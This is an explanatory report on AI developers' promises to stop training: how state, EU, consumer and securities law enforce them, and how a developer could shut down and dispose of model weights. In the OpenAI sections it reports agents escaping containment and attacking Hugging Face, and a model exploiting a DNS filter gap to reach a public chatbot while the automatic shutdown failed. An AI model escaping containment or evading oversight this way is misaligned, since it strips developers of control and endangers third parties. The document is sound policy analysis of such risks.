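California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

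The state's difficulty in getting evidence may matter as much as the legal theory. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If the accusation is true, even an attorney general with subpoena power couldn't learn within a few months what had happened inside the company, and a training run could be over by then.

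Private plaintiffs have also sued over the same hack. Their class action relies on California's computer-crime law and also cites SB 53, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so the plaintiffs will need to win any money under another law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies SB 53's central duty, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general created a unit to enforce the law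 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever their own policies allowed. The governor negotiated a replacement, modeled on California's law, that leaves developers to set their own stop conditions, and the legislature repealed the original text before it took effect.

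The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

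This is closer to a real stop commitment than anything SB 53 requires. The developer still sets the criteria for what counts as acceptable, but it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission, from August 2, 2026 |
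| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. That might deter a short breach, but it is well below the $10 billion at stake in the example of a three-month pause.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

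Congress has considered overriding state AI laws at least twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar clause proposed for the annual defense bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the clause out.

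President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. At the end of September 2026, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse. In November, New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state laws survive for now, but neither a developer planning for 2030 nor anyone relying on its promises can assume they will last.

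### When is a broken promise deceptive?

Consumer-protection law can cover promises that aren't in any framework. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive the public, and Florida's attorney general used such a law against OpenAI in June 2026 over its statements about ChatGPT. Duball noted that Trump's September list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI omitted the commission. States may therefore have to bring most of these cases.

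In California, consumer law may cover a developer's blog post about safety even if the developer argues that the post isn't advertising. Nike made a similar argument when Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that those statements were commercial speech, so false ones could break consumer law. Nike settled for $1.5 million before trial, and the courts never decided whether its statements were false.

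Penalties under California's unfair competition law can exceed those under SB 53. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a judge who counted one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading promise could impose up to $2.5 billion. A judge can also order the company to stop the unlawful conduct.

But breaking a promise isn't in itself deceptive. A company deceives people if it never meant to keep its promise, or if it keeps advertising the promise after abandoning it. A company that meant what it wrote in 2023 and openly changed its mind in 2026 has a good defense. Consumer law is therefore better suited to California's claim that OpenAI described its testing falsely than to a complaint that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

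### Can investors sue over a safety promise?

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 exposed it to claims from public investors. Buyers can sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the false statement caused them to lose money.

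Courts often treat general ethical promises as too vague to mislead an investor. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive left over breaches of the company's conduct code. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code describes aspirations and doesn't guarantee compliance. A lawsuit over a promise to "develop AI responsibly" would probably fail for the same reason, but a promise not to train a specific model until an outside panel approves is much easier to prove false.

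A prospectus can weaken even a specific promise by warning that the company might not keep it. Suppose a developer writes that it plans to pause if a model fails a safety test, but adds that competition may lead it to continue. If it did continue, investors who had read both sentences before buying would struggle to show that the company had misled them. American courts read a prediction together with the warnings around it, and specific warnings can make the prediction too uncertain to rely on. A federal statute gives companies extra protection for predictions that come with such warnings, but not for predictions made in an initial public offering.

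*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of risk warnings. In one, Anthropic states that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. An investor who later complained that Anthropic had missed a dangerous model would have to explain why that warning was not enough.

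Warning that something "may" happen gives a company less protection if it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, reasoning that a warning about a possible event can mislead people if the event has already occurred. A developer that warned its models "could" escape, while hiding an escape it knew about, would be exposed to a similar lawsuit.

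Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Investors can recover damages only if the stock loses value, and a developer that breaks a promise to stop may become more valuable. Massey Energy's investors had a claim only after an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010 and the stock fell. They argued that the company had misrepresented its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. A similar claim against an AI developer would probably come after the disaster that its promise was meant to prevent.

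### Lowering the promise first

The largest gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they mostly enforce the developer's current text. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No one has to approve the change or find the justification persuasive. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold in June can raise the threshold in May and still comply.

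Developers can also keep their stronger promises out of the binding document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. SB 53 would still have punished a lie about either document, but Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons.

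Supporters of these laws reply that requiring public notice can deter a developer from backing away from its promise. A developer that must explain each change risks bad press and angry staff. Its explanation also creates a written record, which an attorney general can compare with internal emails if the stated reason looks false. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

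Public criticism does hurt a developer, and the prospect of it may have prevented some changes that nobody ever heard about. But Anthropic was criticized in February and still sold stock to the public in November. Notice probably deters small, embarrassing retreats better than it deters a developer that is close to something worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also gives careful lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework, since a vague promise is harder to break.

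A legislature could close much of this gap by delaying any weakening of a developer's published framework. If a weaker framework took effect only a year after publication, a developer couldn't abandon its promise just as the conditions for stopping were met. But a mistaken rule would also stay in force for a year, so an independent regulator might need the power to approve urgent corrections.

### Who can order a stop?

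In some industries, the state can stop a company's operations whether or not the company has promised to stop. The US Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart for two years. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. These companies need official permission to operate, so a regulator can suspend that permission while the company proves that its product is safe. American AI developers need no comparable license to train a model.

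New York has a limited exception. From January, New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer with a current statement could still lawfully train a very dangerous model.

Recent proposals for an AI "kill switch" are also narrower than the term suggests. According to Spangler, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in 2026 would require developers to maintain the technical ability to suspend or shut down a system. That would make an order to do so easier to carry out, but someone would still need the authority to give it.

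The European Commission has the clearest power over a leading developer. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. But this power applies to the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to train its successor in Texas. National orders can have similar limits. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month but continued to operate everywhere else.

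China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service offered to the Chinese public, and the government has many informal ways to influence companies based there. In the United States, the federal order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 concerned who could use them and did not stop their development.

No jurisdiction is known to have used a specific legal power to make a leading developer stop training a model because it was too dangerous. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to the closest American equivalent, since a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it. The judge would probably start by requiring safer testing, and OpenAI could appeal.

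A permanent regulator could act sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* proposes that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organization with the funding and supervision it needs to certify evaluators and enforce standards on every company. It could require each developer to include a stop condition in its framework and to get approval before weakening that condition. It would also need the power to suspend a training run while the developer appealed, because a fine imposed after the run would leave the trained model in existence.

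## What would a shutdown involve, and what could defeat it?

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 without a regulator's order. The first halt followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said in August that it had immediately stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. The second halt, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many jobs involving the forthcoming Astra model were still on hold when OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18.

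The new safeguards failed within weeks. On September 20, OpenAI was training a model on a search task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. The run continued another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

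OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and attacking its own system to look for others. Work resumed on October 1, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume the one that had escaped.

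In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job, and that also halts it if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, makes containment the main protection during research. A developer needs such a system to keep a stop commitment, because an order from the board achieves little if a run continues for hours afterward. But people still have to decide to use the system, and they can also restart the job.

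The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work while a rival carries on. OpenAI paused even though, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

They are much weaker evidence about a permanent stop. OpenAI knew which fault it had to fix and decided for itself when it had done enough. Three weeks after it resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. According to KQED, OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again, so it seems to regard pauses as a normal part of development.

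During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a regulator adopted that rule and judged the documents, training would stop by default until the developer had made its safety case. OpenAI's guidelines leave the developer to write its own safety case.

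### Closing a developer in order

If Anthropic's board and founders agreed to close the company, they could halt training within minutes or hours, but the rest of the shutdown would take months.

They would next have to end service to customers. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly available model, which lets a hospital or a software company move to another supplier. If the model were dangerous, customers would be using it for two more months. Anthropic could instead cut off the dangerous model at once and keep an older one running for the notice period. But revenue could fall quickly after the announcement. Customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic remains committed to its computing contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

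Under Delaware law, a dissolving company would then have to pay its creditors, or set money aside for them, before its shareholders received anything. It would have to provide for debts not yet due, pending lawsuits, and claims that nobody has made but that are likely to arise, in some cases up to ten years later. An AI developer might therefore have to reserve money for harm that its models had not yet caused. The company could give creditors a deadline of at least 60 days to file their claims and ask a judge how much to hold back for the uncertain ones. If it paid its shareholders too early, creditors could recover the money from those shareholders.

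Anthropic's creditors could have claims worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion in computing commitments came from the first version of the company's prospectus. An amended version dated November 10 reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276 billion even if it never uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

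| Anthropic's finances in autumn 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| All purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion |
| Part it expects to incur before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, used or not | $276.2 billion |
| Part due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Money on hand before the stock offering, according to Mowshowitz | $131 billion |

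The total overstates what a closure would cost, because Anthropic could leave some contracts early. Its deal with SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But once any minimum term had passed, Anthropic could leave with 90 days' notice, which would cost about $3.75 billion at $1.25 billion a month.

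The $276.2 billion is harder to avoid. If the three suppliers recovered three-quarters of it by renting the capacity to someone else, they would lose about $69 billion, which Anthropic could pay from the money it had in October. If they recovered only a quarter, they would lose about $207 billion, which is more than Anthropic could pay from that money. The new renters would most likely be other AI developers, so the closure that cost Anthropic the least would also give its rivals the most computing power.

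Laying off the staff would cost far less. American law generally requires a large employer to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Some employees would have to stay longer to guard the weights and deal with creditors. Even if everyone stayed for a year, their pay would total only $2.5 billion, based on the figures used earlier for a shutdown fund.

### Why insolvency could put the weights up for sale

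A developer that can't pay its debts may end up in bankruptcy against its directors' wishes. Creditors with undisputed unpaid claims can ask a court to start a bankruptcy case against a company. They can't do this to a charity, so they could force OpenAI Group into bankruptcy but not the OpenAI Foundation.

In a liquidation, a trustee collects the company's property and sells it to repay its creditors. The weights might be worth more than everything else the developer owned. A trustee who deleted them to protect the public would destroy the creditors' best chance of getting their money back. The court can also let a buyer take property free of other people's claims to it, so the buyer might not have to honor the developer's stop commitment.

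The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. Many states objected to a sale without customers' consent. The drug company Regeneron agreed to pay $256 million, but a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder later won with a bid of $305 million. The nonprofit promised to respect customers' privacy, but it also had to outbid Regeneron. If an AI model were sold this way, a careful organization might need hundreds of billions of dollars to keep it from a careless buyer.

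Founders could try to prevent such a sale with a clause that requires deletion if the company goes bankrupt. The clause would probably fail, since bankruptcy law overrides most terms that take away a debtor's property because of its insolvency. The danger should instead trigger deletion, and the developer should act while it still has money.

Bankruptcy judges take public safety into account. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a trustee wanted to abandon property contaminated with toxic oil that was too expensive to clean up. The Supreme Court held that the trustee could not abandon it in violation of state laws that protected the public from identified hazards. A judge would need a similar law to stop a sale of model weights, and the United States has no general ban on selling a dangerous model. The federal government can block a sale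 to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but an American rival with weaker safeguards could lawfully bid.

The safest time to delete the weights is while the company's other assets exceed its creditors' claims, because the creditors will still be paid in full and have little reason to complain. If the claims exceed those assets, deletion makes the creditors poorer, and creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf. With $131 billion of other assets, Anthropic could delete its weights and still pay claims of $69 billion, but it would risk a lawsuit if the claims came to $207 billion.

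A developer can therefore lose the practical ability to delete its weights years before a trigger is met, just by signing more computing contracts. It could avoid this by negotiating the right to cancel each contract for a fixed fee if an independent panel certifies a danger. Suppliers would charge for that right, but a developer that refused to pay would find its promise harder to keep.

Directors may also be tempted by bankruptcy because it can reduce the company's debts. A bankrupt company can get out of a long real-estate lease, and the law then limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth in most cases. If some data-center contracts counted as such leases, bankruptcy could save the company tens of billions of dollars, but the directors would lose control over who gets the weights.

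### Should the developer delete, seal or hand over the weights?

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model that it had released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The commitment doesn't clearly prevent Anthropic from deleting weights when it dissolves, and it doesn't cover a dangerous model that the company never put into wide use. But researchers would still have reasons to keep the models after the company dissolved.

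| Option | If the alarm was false | Main remaining danger | What creditors receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the weights | Nobody can recover the model | Hidden or stolen copies | Nothing |
| Seal them in storage | Their holders can reopen them | Theft, or pressure on the holders | Nothing, unless someone buys them |
| Transfer them to a public body | The government can return or release them | The government uses them | A price, if the government pays one |

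Deletion offers the most protection if the developer can reach every copy of the model, including backups and copies on its suppliers' servers. If every copy is stored encrypted, the developer can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key. This would not affect a copy that someone had already decrypted and stolen, and nobody can prove that no such copy exists. Anyone who kept the training data and code could also train a similar model.

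A lawsuit can temporarily make deletion illegal, because a company must preserve relevant evidence. In 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, after The New York Times and other publishers sued it over copyright. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state could argue that OpenAI must keep the models involved.

Sealing the weights is better when the alarm may be false, because researchers can study the model and reverse the decision. The developer could encrypt the weights and split the key among five institutions so that any three together could decrypt them. If each institution had a 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least three being compromised would be about 0.1%. The risk would be higher if one government could pressure several of the institutions.

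The history of smallpox suggests that sealed storage can last much longer than people intend. After the world eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the remaining official stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization's member states planned to destroy them in 1999 but postponed it, and the stocks still exist. In 2014, scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. Model weights are far easier to copy than a virus, so a forgotten copy is a greater worry.

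A government could guard the weights better than a small nonprofit could, and it could afford to pay the creditors for them. But it might want to use the model for spying or war. A developer closing to keep a model out of use would need a law restricting the government's use of it, since a later administration could change an ordinary policy.

A developer with plenty of money should probably seal the weights first and delete them only after a second team has confirmed the danger. It should also give up ownership of the sealed weights early, because if it still owned them when it went bankrupt, the trustee could try to sell them. Bankruptcy courts can undo a gift that an insolvent company made in the previous two years, and sometimes an older one.

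### What if the researchers join a rival?

Even a perfect deletion would leave the developer's knowledge in its employees' heads. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. If most of the staff joined one rival, the closure might speed that rival up.

Something similar happened without a closure in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's employees, including two of its co-founders, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a much smaller business, and Microsoft gained the team without buying the company. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff during the revolt of November 2023 could have had the same effect.

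A closing developer could keep its researchers on the payroll to work on safety, but they would be free to resign, and a rival could offer more. Whether they leave for a rival depends largely on why they think the company is closing. Researchers who have seen convincing evidence of danger may not want to build the same system elsewhere, so the developer should show them as much of that evidence as it safely can.

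### Could investors stop the closure?

Investors may pressure a developer long before it closes. The Information reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If Anthropic's board voted to close, shareholders could sue, but a court would probably defer to directors who had studied the danger carefully.

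The shareholders could still do serious damage by delaying the closure. Suppose a judge ordered the company to preserve its weights and keep its contracts in force for six months while the case continued. With $70.7 billion of obligations due in a year, the delay could cost about $35 billion. A company that could have paid all its creditors at the start might be insolvent by the end, and a bankruptcy trustee would then decide what to do with the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a large reserve and asking the judge for a quick trial.

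### Could the government keep a developer open?

The US government has already threatened to compel an AI developer to serve it. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that unless he agreed within a few days, Hegseth would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei objected that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

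Anthropic did not give in. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, which Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It turned to OpenAI and accepted OpenAI's own limits, which also covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Briefly's *Pentagon approves OpenAI safety red lines after dumping Anthropic*. Having another supplier made it easier for the government to do without Claude. It would have a stronger reason to force a developer to stay open if no other company had a comparable model.

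Under the Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. In January 2001, President Clinton used the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep delivering to a California utility that they feared couldn't pay them. Officials could try to use the Act the same way to make a developer keep running an existing model.

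It is less clear whether they could make the developer train a new one. The regulations under the Act generally let a company reject an order for a product or service it doesn't supply. The developer could argue that a more capable model, or a version of Claude without its restrictions, is a product it doesn't supply. No court has settled how this rule applies to AI. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to make researchers stay. The Act's original 1950 power to seize private property lapsed in 1953, and Congress must periodically renew most of what remains.

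An order under the Act could still undo a carefully written stop commitment. The Act protects companies from damages and penalties for what they do to comply with it. If a developer had promised three nonprofits by contract that it would not run its model, and the government then ordered it to run the model, the developer would have a strong defense against paying them damages. A board that had reluctantly agreed to stop might welcome the order.

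Officials can also use other laws to prevent a closure. After years of preparation, a Michigan utility planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, the Energy Department used emergency powers to order the plant to stay available for 90 days, and later renewed the order. The political case for keeping a leading AI developer open could be much stronger. After OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

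A developer that deletes its model's weights after being ordered to preserve them may be committing a crime, but no order can restore weights that are already gone. This gives directors who fear intervention a reason to delete first and announce the closure afterward. Customers, employees and creditors would then get no warning, and the model would be gone before anyone outside the company could check whether the danger was real.
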